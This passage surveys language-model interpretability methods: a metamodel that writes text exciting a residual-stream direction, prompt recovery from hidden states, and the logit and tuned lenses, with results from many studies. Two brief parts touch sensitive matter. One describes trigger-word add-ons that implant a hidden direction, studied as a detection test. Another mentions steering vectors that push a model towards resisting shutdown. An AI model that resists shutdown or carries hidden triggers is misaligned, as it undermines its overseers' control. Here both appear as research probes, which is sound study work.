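A search has to be rerun for every direction. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model, called a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM), to write text that excites a given direction. The MAEM starts as a copy of the model under study, here the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Its prompt contains a placeholder token. After the second block, the researchers scale the direction $v$ to the length of the state at that token and add it to the state. The MAEM then writes a short text $x$.

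An unmodified copy of the original model reads this text without receiving $v$. The reward is the highest cosine similarity between $v$ and the hidden state $h_t(x)$ at any token $t$:

$$s(v,x) = \max_t \cos(v, h_t(x)).$$

The states come from layer 42, and during training only the last 16 tokens count. The MAEM first learns from 8 million pairs of a direction and a text. Half pair activations with the text that produced them, and half pair SAE directions with their strongest examples from a corpus. The MAEM then writes eight texts for each direction, and reinforcement learning makes the texts with higher rewards more likely. Neither stage requires anyone to label data or guess what a direction means.

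The first test used 486 activations from documents kept out of training. All activations in the model share a large common component, so the researchers subtracted the average activation before measuring similarity.

| Method | Average similarity to the target |
| --- | --- |
| MAEM, best of 8 texts | 0.82 |
| Natural-language autoencoder, best of 2 texts | 0.61 |
| Corpus search, 10 million tokens | 0.57 |
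| EPO (64 targets only) | 0.40 |
| GCG (64 targets only) | 0.39 |

Even a single MAEM text beat the corpus on 92% of the targets. The natural-language autoencoder is a verbalizer, so its lower score is weak evidence of how useful its descriptions are. The comparison with the corpus depends on the corpus's size, since each doubling added about 0.025 to its score. If that continued, the corpus would need about ten more doublings to catch up, which would bring it to roughly 10 billion tokens. That is a lot of text to scan for one direction, but not unusual for a large project.

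The MAEM was trained only on English web text, but it beat a search of the relevant corpus in 12 of 21 other languages and technical domains. It lost in seven, including Hindi, Thai and the proof language Lean. A high-scoring text also may not be in the target language. For Greek targets, a language classifier identified only 36% of the MAEM's best texts as Greek, compared with 84% of the top corpus passages.

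A text written for an SAE feature succeeds if it activates the feature at all. Across 512 features from an SAE that the MAEM had not trained on, the best of eight texts activated the feature 89% of the time, and activated it more strongly than the strongest corpus example 31% of the time. Many failures involved rare features or features that depend on a position in a structure. The MAEM failed on 29% of features for lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of features for topics. Another language model, given 16 corpus passages for each feature instead of the direction, activated 95% of the features. So suitable text exists for many of the failures, and the direction alone may not contain enough information about the context in which the feature fires.

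De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tried steering vectors, which were absent from the training data. They built 334 of these, each by averaging the activations of 48 texts that expressed a concept and subtracting the average for 48 that did not. They trained another 119 to push the model towards a behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. For each vector, they gave a judge model eight texts and had it choose the concept or behaviour from ten options.

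| Method | Concepts identified | Behaviours identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAEM | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Jacobian lens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Corpus search | 61.4% | 51.3% |

The MAEM and the autoencoder performed about equally well. The result for behaviours is encouraging because those vectors are meant to change the output, while the MAEM searches for input text. But choosing from ten options is much easier than naming a concept from scratch, and the MAEM's accuracy fell to 70% for concepts in code and 42% in mathematics. The judge caused some errors. For example, all 64 texts for a vector representing structured lists were lists, but their items were about politics and the judge chose by topic instead of format.

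### What one forward pass can confirm

Anyone can check a MAEM's text by running it once through the original model and measuring the similarity to $v$. This shows whether the text is enough to produce a state that points at least partly in the direction of $v$. A claim such as "this direction represents legal language" has no equally direct test, because someone first has to decide what would count as evidence for it.

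Text built to excite a direction does not establish what else excites it. When a language model wrote descriptions of SAE features from MAEM texts, they covered only 38% of the corpus passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus examples. One feature responded to reports of scientific findings in general, but its strongest MAEM texts all described an analysis that had identified many known compounds. The test somewhat favours the corpus examples, which came from the same kind of source as the test passages and were longer than the MAEM texts. Still, the gap is large, and choosing more varied MAEM texts barely reduced it.

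*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, reports a similar result for neurons. A model working from descriptions of neurons wrote texts that activated them more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. But some neurons have more than one role, and the strongest text for one role may never show the other. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Strong activations are still a sensible place to start, because removing the weakest 92% of a model's neuron activations increased its prediction error by only 2.9%, though an average over ordinary text can hide a rare case that matters a great deal.

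The check also can't show which words in a text are right. One prompt asked for the capital of the largest island nation without naming Indonesia. The MAEM named Indonesia in seven of eight texts, but the similarity peaked at the final word, "at", and was close to zero at "Indonesia". The autoencoder's texts named Australia or New Zealand instead and reached about the same similarity. On a question about the country most famous for Carnival, which is Brazil, the MAEM named Jamaica in seven of eight texts.

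Low similarity can also be misleading. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small add-ons to the model that respond to a trigger word by writing a fixed direction into the residual stream, which leads the model to produce an unrelated list of words. "Norway", for example, led to "rage, hate, destroy". When the MAEM received only the written direction, 85% of its texts contained a word from the list. This figure is slightly inflated, because the researchers tried each direction with both signs and kept the better result. The best of 16 texts for each direction had an average similarity of just 0.066, about what a corpus search finds for a random direction. The best corpus passages had a higher similarity, 0.088, but only 2% of the top passages contained a word from the list. Selecting the texts with the highest similarity would therefore have discarded the MAEM texts that revealed the list.

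### Recovering the prompt itself

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that when a hidden state came from a real prompt, that exact prompt can in principle be recovered. For two different prompts, the distance between the final states at the last token is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero. Random initialization therefore has probability zero of landing in the zero-volume set, and they show that gradient descent does not move the weights into it. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same state.

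The proof shows that the states differ, but not that they differ by much. It also assumes smooth components, and its conclusion can fail if the weights are rounded to fewer digits. The accompanying algorithm, SIPIT, needs the states at every position. At the first position, it tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state. It then fixes that token and moves to the next position, where again only one token is unknown. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from a single final state to future work.

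*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) uses the continuous search that works badly for exciting neurons. The method adjusts an embedding until it reproduces the observed hidden state, then tests nearby tokens with a forward pass. This is easier than exciting a neuron because a real token is known to produce the target. On 10-token prompts for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. With twice as many steps and five times as many candidates, this rose to 97.5%. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. However, the larger search allowed up to 10,000 candidates per position, about a fifth of the vocabulary, and SIPIT recovered every prompt in a comparison on 100 prompts.

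These results matter for privacy, but they reveal little about what the model did with the prompt. Perfect recovery of "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" returns only those words, which don't include "spider". The recovered text would be the same if the model had wrongly learned that spiders have six legs. It is also the same at every layer where recovery works, so it can't show what changed between layers.

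*InversionView* (2024) extends inversion by examining the whole set of inputs that lead to an activation. The activation preserves the information those inputs share and loses whatever varies among them. Because a complete final state almost always belongs to one prompt, the set is useful when it includes inputs with similar activations as well as identical ones.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, then gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked it questions. It named the right currency for a country 82% of the time, against 79% for a verbalizer with access to the activations. It did worse on athletes' sports, at 76% against 84%, but the results were close on most of the six tasks. A verbalizer's correct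 answer may therefore come from the prompt and general knowledge rather than from anything the original model computed.

The same doubt applies to some of the MAEM's most impressive texts. One passage described a ration book kept in a drawer and letters that stopped after a telegram. It did not mention a war, but all eight MAEM texts did. The hidden state may have contained the idea of war, or the MAEM may have reconstructed the scene and supplied the word itself. To find out, one could remove a direction for "war" from the state and check whether the word still appears.

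## What appears when a middle layer is read with the model's own output matrix?

A logit lens reading is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers did nothing. It can change from layer to layer, unlike a recovered prompt.

### Leaving out the later layers

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the lens from the way the residual stream adds things up. Let $F_k$ stand for everything that block $k$ adds to the stream, from attention and the MLP together. In a model with $L$ blocks, the final state is the state after block $\ell$ plus whatever the later blocks add, so the logits are

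$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big).$$

The logit lens sets the sum to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell).$$

The reading differs from the model's real output only because it omits the sum of the later layers' updates. At the last layer there are no later updates, so the two are equal. The method needs no training and takes one matrix multiplication per state.

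For example, suppose hidden states have two dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens. The rows of the unembedding matrix are (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "Rome" and (1, 1) for "the". If the state in a middle layer is (3, 1), the logit for "Paris" is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6. The logits for "Rome" and "the" are 2 and 4, so softmax gives "Paris" a probability of about 87%. This example leaves out normalization because layer normalization would turn almost every two-dimensional state into (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

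Now suppose that the state was (1, 1) a few blocks earlier, and that the later blocks will add (−2, 2):

| Stage | State | Logits for "Paris", "Rome", "the" | Probability of "Paris" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | (1, 1) | 2, 2, 2 | 33% |
| Middle | (3, 1) | 6, 2, 4 | 87% |
| Final | (1, 3) | 2, 6, 4 | 2% |

The lens gives "Paris" a clear lead at a middle layer, but the model's final output is "Rome". The reading is still correct, because it shows what the model would predict without the later blocks. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, warns that a middle-layer reading can differ from the final output.

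In the example, the row for "the" lies halfway between the other two, so its logit is always their average and it can never come first on its own. The largest version of GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens but only 1,600 dimensions, so its logits can't all vary independently either. Some words near the top of a reading may be there only because their rows resemble the row of a word that the model is promoting.

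### GPT-2 in 2020

In *interpreting GPT*, the 2020 blog post that introduced the lens, nostalgebraist applied it to the 48-layer version of GPT-2. He used part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input and recorded the top token at each layer and position. Very early layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow predictions, such as words with the right part of speech, and then better ones, although some of these phases were sometimes missing. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually already near the top of the ranking.

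Some of the intermediate predictions are easy to understand. After "an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" and then "oregressive", which correctly completes "autoregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million" in the middle layers, but the model's final prediction was a comma. The abstract continues with "billion". So the lens can show a sensible candidate that differs from the final prediction, even when both are wrong.

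GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a reading taken before the first block more or less returns the current token. Judging by KL divergence, though, the reading after the first block already looked more like the final output than like the input. nostalgebraist, who had expected a gradual shift from the current token to the prediction, speculated that GPT works mostly in "predictive space" from the start.

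He later softened this claim. Commenters pointed out that KL divergence isn't a distance, because it changes when you swap the two distributions, and suggested comparing each layer with the input as well as the output. The jump after the first block was still there but much smaller. Many input tokens kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the text explains that people sometimes mean a state of matter by "plasma", and then starts another sentence with "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" again, but at the position where it makes this prediction, the word ranks poorly through almost the whole network and reaches the top only in the last few layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the word remains strikingly well preserved. The simplest explanation is that the model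 kept the word where it first occurred and attention copied it across near the end. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens for this purpose, though he noted that "G" and "PT" were rare too and weren't preserved nearly as well. Either way, a poor rank at one position doesn't mean that the word is missing from the model's state as a whole. He cautioned that the lens shows only some of what is going on.

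nostalgebraist pointed out that the output matrix doesn't have to work on a middle layer, since a model could do exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate the state at every layer, and the lens would then return nonsense. He gave two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. A block adds its result to the existing state, so changing the whole coordinate system is harder than leaving most of the state alone. Training also usually penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. Four changes of size 1 have a sum of squares of 4, while a single change of size 4 has 16.

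These reasons to expect the lens to work don't guarantee that it will. It often fails on several later models, including BLOOM, OPT and GPT-Neo, and these failures led to the tuned lens.

### Applying the same matrix to weights and features

Without normalization, the logits of a sum are the sum of the logits:

$$W_U(h + u) = W_U h + W_U u.$$

In the example above, the blocks between the early and middle stages added (2, 0). That update has logits of 4, 0 and 2, and adding them to the early logits of 2, 2 and 2 gives the middle logits of 6, 2 and 4. Because logits add in this way, researchers can project what a component adds to the stream on its own. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known case in which researchers projected attention head outputs as a model completed a sentence with a person's name. Some heads raised the correct name's logit and others lowered it.

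Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, did this for single neurons. The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i m_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the fixed vector that neuron $i$ writes and $m_i$ is how strongly the neuron fires on this input. The projection $W_U v_i$ ranks the vocabulary once and for all. When the neuron fires, it multiplies each token's probability by $e^{m_i (w_t \cdot v_i)}$, before softmax rescales everything to add up to 1. A neuron that writes (1, 0) and fires with strength 2 would multiply the probability of "Paris" by about 55 and of "the" by about 7, and leave "Rome" alone until the rescaling.

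To see whether these rankings mean anything, graduate students looked at the top 30 tokens for each neuron in a random sample and marked patterns shared by at least four tokens. One GPT-2 neuron had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top, and another had units of measurement. On average, 37% of the top tokens for GPT-2 neurons belonged to some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. In WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 55% and 23%. The projections clearly contain more patterns than random vectors do, but most of the top tokens for GPT-2 neurons fitted none. Geva and colleagues think the true share of tokens that fit a pattern is higher, because the task was hard and took 8.5 minutes per neuron.

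Whole MLP outputs were much harder to read. Excluding patterns of punctuation and common function words, only 12% of their top tokens fitted a pattern in GPT-2 and 20% in WikiLM, about as low as for random vectors. An MLP output is the sum of vectors from thousands of neurons, and this sum can be unreadable even when the individual vectors are readable.

They also used the rankings to change the model's behaviour. They spent less than five minutes finding ten GPT-2 neurons with top tokens such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed those neurons at a high activation. On 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Blocking a list of banned words only reduced it to 46.9%. This is good evidence that the top tokens of these ten neurons predicted their effect on the model's output. It is weaker evidence about neurons in general, since another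 ten, chosen with an automatic toxicity score, only reduced the share to 52.7%. Fixing the ten hand-picked neurons also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 21.7 to 25.3.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar et al., 2022) extended the projection to all of a transformer's weight matrices. In each attention head, one matrix determines how the token the head attends to changes the state at the current position. Multiplying this matrix by the embedding matrix on both sides produces a table with a row and a column for every token. Each entry estimates how much attending to one token promotes another. A second table, built from the head's other weights, estimates which tokens attend to which. For GPT-2, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers look only at the highest-scoring pairs. In one head, Dar and colleagues found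 "East", "West" and "North" paired with "Middle". In another, they found women's names such as "Anne" and "Marie" paired with "woman" and "women".

We can't tell from these examples how common readable heads are, because the researchers picked a few by hand out of 384. A comparison between models is more convincing. The researchers took two copies of BERT trained from different random weights, projected the weights of both onto the vocabulary, and matched layers by similarity. Layers mostly matched the layer at the same depth in the other copy. Without the projection, the matching looked random. So the vocabulary provides a common frame for comparing separately trained models, even though BERT's output stage includes a nonlinear step that the theory doesn't cover.

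Dar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then projected the change in its weights. Words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence" ranked highest, but only for the matrices that read from the residual stream, not for those that write to it. One would expect the reverse, since the unembedding matrix reads what other components have written. Perhaps this happened because the fine-tuned model ended in a classifier and no longer had to produce words.

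The projection also works on SAE feature directions and steering vectors. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) uses it to sort features with little computation, based on how each feature's scores are distributed across the vocabulary. For example, a feature that strongly promotes a few tokens has a distribution with a long tail.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured how often such a reading makes sense at each depth. They counted a feature as readable if its top tokens were similar in spelling and in embedding and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features passed in the early layers, but more than half did in the last one. When they used the input embedding matrix to read the tokens that a feature responds to, the pattern reversed, with many readable features early on and hardly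 any after the first third of the model. In Gemma 2, which uses one matrix for both input and output, the share of readable features was high at both ends of the model and low in the middle. Changing the thresholds for readability changed the percentages but hardly changed the shape of these curves.

This helps explain why early layers produce nonsense when read with the output matrix. At least in Llama, many early features are clearly connected to the tokens they detect rather than to tokens they promote, so the output matrix is the wrong one for interpreting them.

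Liu and Deng also removed readable features one at a time, on the prompt that activated each feature most, and measured the logit of its top token. The logit typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with at most 0.13 when they removed an unreadable feature of similar size. Some of this change is nearly guaranteed, because removing a vector from the stream also removes its direct contribution to the logits. But the experiment also shows that later layers don't usually cancel that contribution.

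### When does an answer first appear?

Much current work uses the lens to find the layer at which something happens. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a 28-layer model whose prompt tells it not to use a particular word. Through layer 21, the lens gives the forbidden word a probability near zero whether or not the model later obeys. The probabilities for the two cases diverge only in layers 22 to 27, which the study suggests is where the instruction takes effect or fails to.

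That conclusion is a little hasty, because if the lens gives every candidate almost no probability before layer 22, it couldn't show an earlier difference even if there were one. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), which studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, a linear probe could recover the answer to simple arithmetic as early as layer 5, but the lens converged on it only around layer 8. The layer where an answer appears in the lens is therefore best treated as the latest point at which the model could have computed it. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which uses the lens to study how models choose between scripts, considers only the last ten layers because earlier readings can be poorly calibrated. It also doesn't treat a readable word as evidence of cause.

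In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) combined probes with the lens to find out why language models miscount letters. They gave open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" almost every time, while Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers about evenly, regardless of the word.

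Yet in most layers, linear probes recovered the right count from the state at the word's last token more than 80% of the time. The test words were not in the probes' training data, so memorizing words can't explain this accuracy. The probes could also recover the count when the model went on to give a wrong answer.

Datta and colleagues then used the lens to follow the prediction at the end of the prompt. At each step they subtracted the probability of the correct count from the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. A growing gap means the prediction is moving towards the wrong answer. In Qwen, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, attention in the last layer by 9, and the last MLP by 8. In Llama, nearly all the widening came from the last MLP, which added about 7.5 points. They conclude that the models compute the right answer and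 a few late components then suppress it.

The lens results support this less strongly than they appear to. The researchers ran the lens on only about 100 prompts, all of which the model had answered wrongly, so the gap had to be positive by the end. In early layers, the lens usually gives all the digits almost no probability, and the gap is close to zero. The gap therefore had to grow at some point, and we would expect it to grow late for almost any wrong answer. The measure also can't distinguish a fall in the correct answer's score from a rise in the wrong one's, and only a fall would count as suppression. The researchers could have made the case much clearer by showing the correct digit's logit at each layer, along with the same curves for prompts that the model answered correctly.

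Another, simpler explanation for some of the errors is that some information seems to get lost between the end of the word and the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. In Qwen, the probes were less accurate at the last token than at the end of the word, staying below 80%.

A separate experiment gives the suppression account some support. Datta and colleagues copied activations from one prompt into a run on another prompt with a different word or letter, which should push the model towards the first prompt's answer. This had little effect for most attention heads, but for one head in Qwen's last layer it consistently made the first prompt's correct answer less likely, as one would expect if that head suppresses the correct count. It therefore seems likely that some late components suppress the answer, but it is unclear how many of the errors they cause.

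Larger and instruction-tuned versions, with up to 9 billion parameters, showed much the same pattern. But all of these models are fairly small, date from 2024, and had to answer in a single forward pass. A model that first writes out the letters one by one can spread the count over several passes.

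## What does the tuned lens correct, and what does it add?

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. In 2021, nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and found little useful information. He then passed each middle state through the model's last block before applying the output matrix, which helped only partly. On the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, even this extended lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32.

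In 2023, Belrose and colleagues documented more failures of the logit lens. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. When the input token is "times", for example, the lens may show "times" in layer after layer, and we learn nothing about the model's prediction for the next token.

Readings that look sensible can still be biased, meaning that the lens consistently gives some tokens more probability than the model does and others less. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many positions in ordinary text, once for the lens at layer $\ell$ and once for the model's final output. Writing these averages as $\bar q_\ell$ and $\bar p$, the bias is the KL divergence between them:

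$$\mathrm{bias}_\ell = \sum_t \bar p_t \log_2 \frac{\bar p_t}{\bar q_{\ell,t}}.$$

For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A bias of 4 bits means the lens gives a typical predicted token about a sixteenth of the average probability it should have. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

Bias is a problem for anyone who reads successive layers as a prediction taking shape. If the lens assigns too little probability to "the" in the middle layers, that probability will usually rise towards the end whatever the text is about, so the rise isn't evidence that the model has worked something out. Belrose and colleagues contrast this with the beliefs of a rational agent, which shouldn't change in a predictable direction.

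But a lens can have low bias without being informative. For example, a lens that ignored the text and always returned the model's average prediction would have no bias.

### Constant offsets and drifting coordinates

Belrose and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that the logit lens sets the later layers' updates to zero, when their average may be far from zero. In the earlier example with "Paris", "Rome" and "the", suppose the later blocks add (0, 3) on every prompt, plus a vector that depends on the text. The logit lens leaves out the (0, 3), which lowers its logit for "Rome" by 6 and its logit for "the" by 3 every time. Adding a constant vector to the state before reading it would fix this.

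The second cause is that the representation itself changes from layer to layer. This is possible because only the last layers have to match the unembedding matrix, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*.

To see how much this happens, Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of hidden states at different layers. A covariance matrix records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. In Pythia 12B, from layer 4 onward, two entries vary so much that they dominate the comparison. With those two removed, the matrices were steadily less similar the farther apart the layers were. The final layer often differed sharply even from the ones just before it.

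Outlier entries can distort a reading through normalization alone. In a state with 1,000 entries of about 1 or −1 and one entry of 100, the standard deviation is about 3.3, compared with about 1 without the outlier, so normalization shrinks the ordinary entries by an extra factor of 3.3. If the model usually removes the outlier before the final layer, a lens applied to an earlier state will make the other entries too small.

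### Training a translator for each layer

The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned constant vector $b_\ell$ at each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ a translator. The constant $b_\ell$ makes up for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's coordinates into the final layer's. For instance, if a layer in the two-dimensional example stored its coordinates in the opposite order, $A_\ell$ could swap them back.

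The model stays frozen while the translators learn to minimize the average KL divergence from its final output $p$ to the lens's output:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\big].$$

The tuned lens trains each translator to match the model's own prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. Training on the correct next token would push a translator to learn facts about language that are absent from the model, and the reading would then overstate what the model has learned.

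Each translator starts as the identity ($A_\ell = I$ and $b_\ell = 0$), so before training the tuned lens is exactly the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or roughly 66 million tokens. The text preferably comes from data the model's developers set aside during pretraining. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

One could instead learn a new unembedding matrix for every layer, much as earlier researchers trained separate classifiers on the layers of image networks, but this takes many more parameters. For the largest GPT-2, a translator's matrix has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, about 2.6 million, while a new unembedding matrix would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembedding matrices also needed more training steps and larger batches, and often had worse perplexity after training.

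Translators still become very large for large models, because their parameter count grows with the square of the state's length. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, needed 482 translators to read six places in every layer of Llama-3.3-70B. At full size, these would have about 32 billion parameters, nearly half as many as the model. The team restricted each translator to the identity plus a low-rank matrix (the product of two thin matrices), which cut the trainable parameters by up to 98.4%.

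On GPT-2 Small, low-rank translators with about a sixth of the usual parameters had an average KL divergence of 0.60 from the model's output, compared with 0.54 for full-size ones. The full-size translators were not close to low-rank, so quite different matrices predicted the output almost equally well. This is a reason not to treat a translator's matrix as a description of what the later layers do.

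### How well does it predict?

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. It had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth, and its predictions generally improved from one layer to the next. Its bias was also much lower. It worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens had failed.

They also checked whether a translator trained on one layer works on another. The loss rose only modestly for nearby layers. The increase was smaller for pairs of layers with more similar covariance matrices (a rank correlation of −0.78), as expected if the translators correct drift. Moving a translator from a layer with the outlier entries to one without them raised the loss more than the reverse.

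Translators also work on fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained on. Vicuna 13B is a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA 13B. Translators trained on LLaMA did about as well on Vicuna's conversations as ones trained on Vicuna itself, and on general web text they added at most 0.3 bits per byte of KL divergence. Researchers can therefore use the same lens throughout fine-tuning to track how a model changes.

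The tuned lens requires only that layers add to a running total, so it can also be applied to models without attention. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, trained tuned lenses for Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent language models. The tuned lens again had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth.

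The tuned lens has been less successful on images. Some language models accept pictures, which they process as a series of visual tokens, one for each patch of the image. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on these tokens for four combinations of a language model and an image encoder. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one combination and did worse on the other three, probably because such models usually don't learn to predict the next image patch, so their output at those positions is a poor target for training the lens.

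### Does the model use the same directions as the lens?

A lens could predict the output well by relying on information the model never uses. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which finds the directions that matter most to the lens and removes them from the model.

For a direction $v$, they replace each state's component along $v$ with its average over the dataset. They use the average because setting the component to zero could push the state outside its normal range, and a constant that carries no information would then look important. Writing $r(h, v)$ for the changed state, the influence of $v$ on a lens $f$ is

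$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big].$$

They search for the most influential direction, then for the most influential one perpendicular to it, and so on. They then remove each direction from the model's own state and measure how much the model's output changes.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens overall, and even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

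A direction could matter to both the lens and the model but change their predictions in different ways. A second test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the state's components along the ten most influential directions at each layer with those from another text, then compared how the lens's and the model's predictions changed. The changes agreed more at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

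There is decent evidence that the tuned lens relies on directions that the model also uses. This evidence does not show whether the model has already turned them into the answer at the layer being read.

### Going straight from the clues to the answer

The training loss rewards a translator for matching the final output, however it does so. Suppose that, for the prompt about the animal that spins webs, a middle state has one direction for "spider" and another for "number of legs", but only later layers combine them into "8". A linear map can't combine them the way a later layer might, but it can raise the score of "8" a little for each direction, and the two increases together may make "8" the top prediction. The tuned lens would then show an answer that the model has not yet computed.

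Causal basis extraction would not catch this. If the lens maps "spider" to "8", removing "spider" changes both the lens's output and the model's, which is the agreement the test measures. Training the translator to match the model's own output doesn't help either. It keeps the translator from learning facts that are absent from the model, but not from predicting the results of later layers.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether Llama-2 passes through English when it works in other languages. When the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the logit lens showed "flower" in the middle layers and the Chinese word only near the end. They decided against the tuned lens because its training would "optimize away" the English word by teaching the lens to turn those middle states into the final Chinese word.

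*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, with layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth. On a question that the model answers by way of "Mars" and then "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens detects what kind of word the answer will be and then shows the most likely word of that kind. If so, the lens showed the correct colour partly by chance. Asking about a planet of another colour would be a simple check.

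Their main conclusion is that the tuned lens is the least useful of the three lenses for finding intermediate concepts, even though it predicts the model's output best at every depth.

### A lens that ignores its input

The tuned lens has a more basic problem in the earliest layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where Gurnee and colleagues conclude that it "is ignoring the input". For each token, they compared the direction that the tuned lens reads with the one that the logit lens reads. The cosine similarity was about 0.9 from layer 0 to layer 33, so the learned matrix changed the directions very little. Yet the two lenses gave very different predictions, and this difference almost disappeared when the researchers removed the constant $b_\ell$. The tuned lens's whole advantage in these layers came from this vector, which is the same for every input.

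It may seem odd that a constant could improve predictions so much. For any lens that returns the same distribution $q$ on every input, the training loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\bar p)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,q).$$

The first part doesn't depend on $q$. The second is the bias that Belrose and colleagues measured, and it falls to zero when $q$ equals the model's average prediction. That average is close to the frequency of each word. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) likewise says that a language model that knows nothing about the context does best by predicting each word according to its frequency.

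The tuned lens also adds a constant before normalization. If the constant is large, normalizing the sum shrinks the state's contribution. The lens can therefore replace a noisy reading with word frequencies, which lowers its bias, training loss and perplexity without revealing anything about the state. So low perplexity in an early layer is weak evidence that the layer contains a prediction.

This affects how we should read *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), which used the tuned lens to argue that language models begin with statistical guesses and refine them later. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third in the final output. Around 80% of those early predictions later changed. The logit lens showed mostly rare tokens in the same layers.

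Gupta and colleagues considered whether the lens was producing the common words itself, and they give three reasons to think it wasn't:

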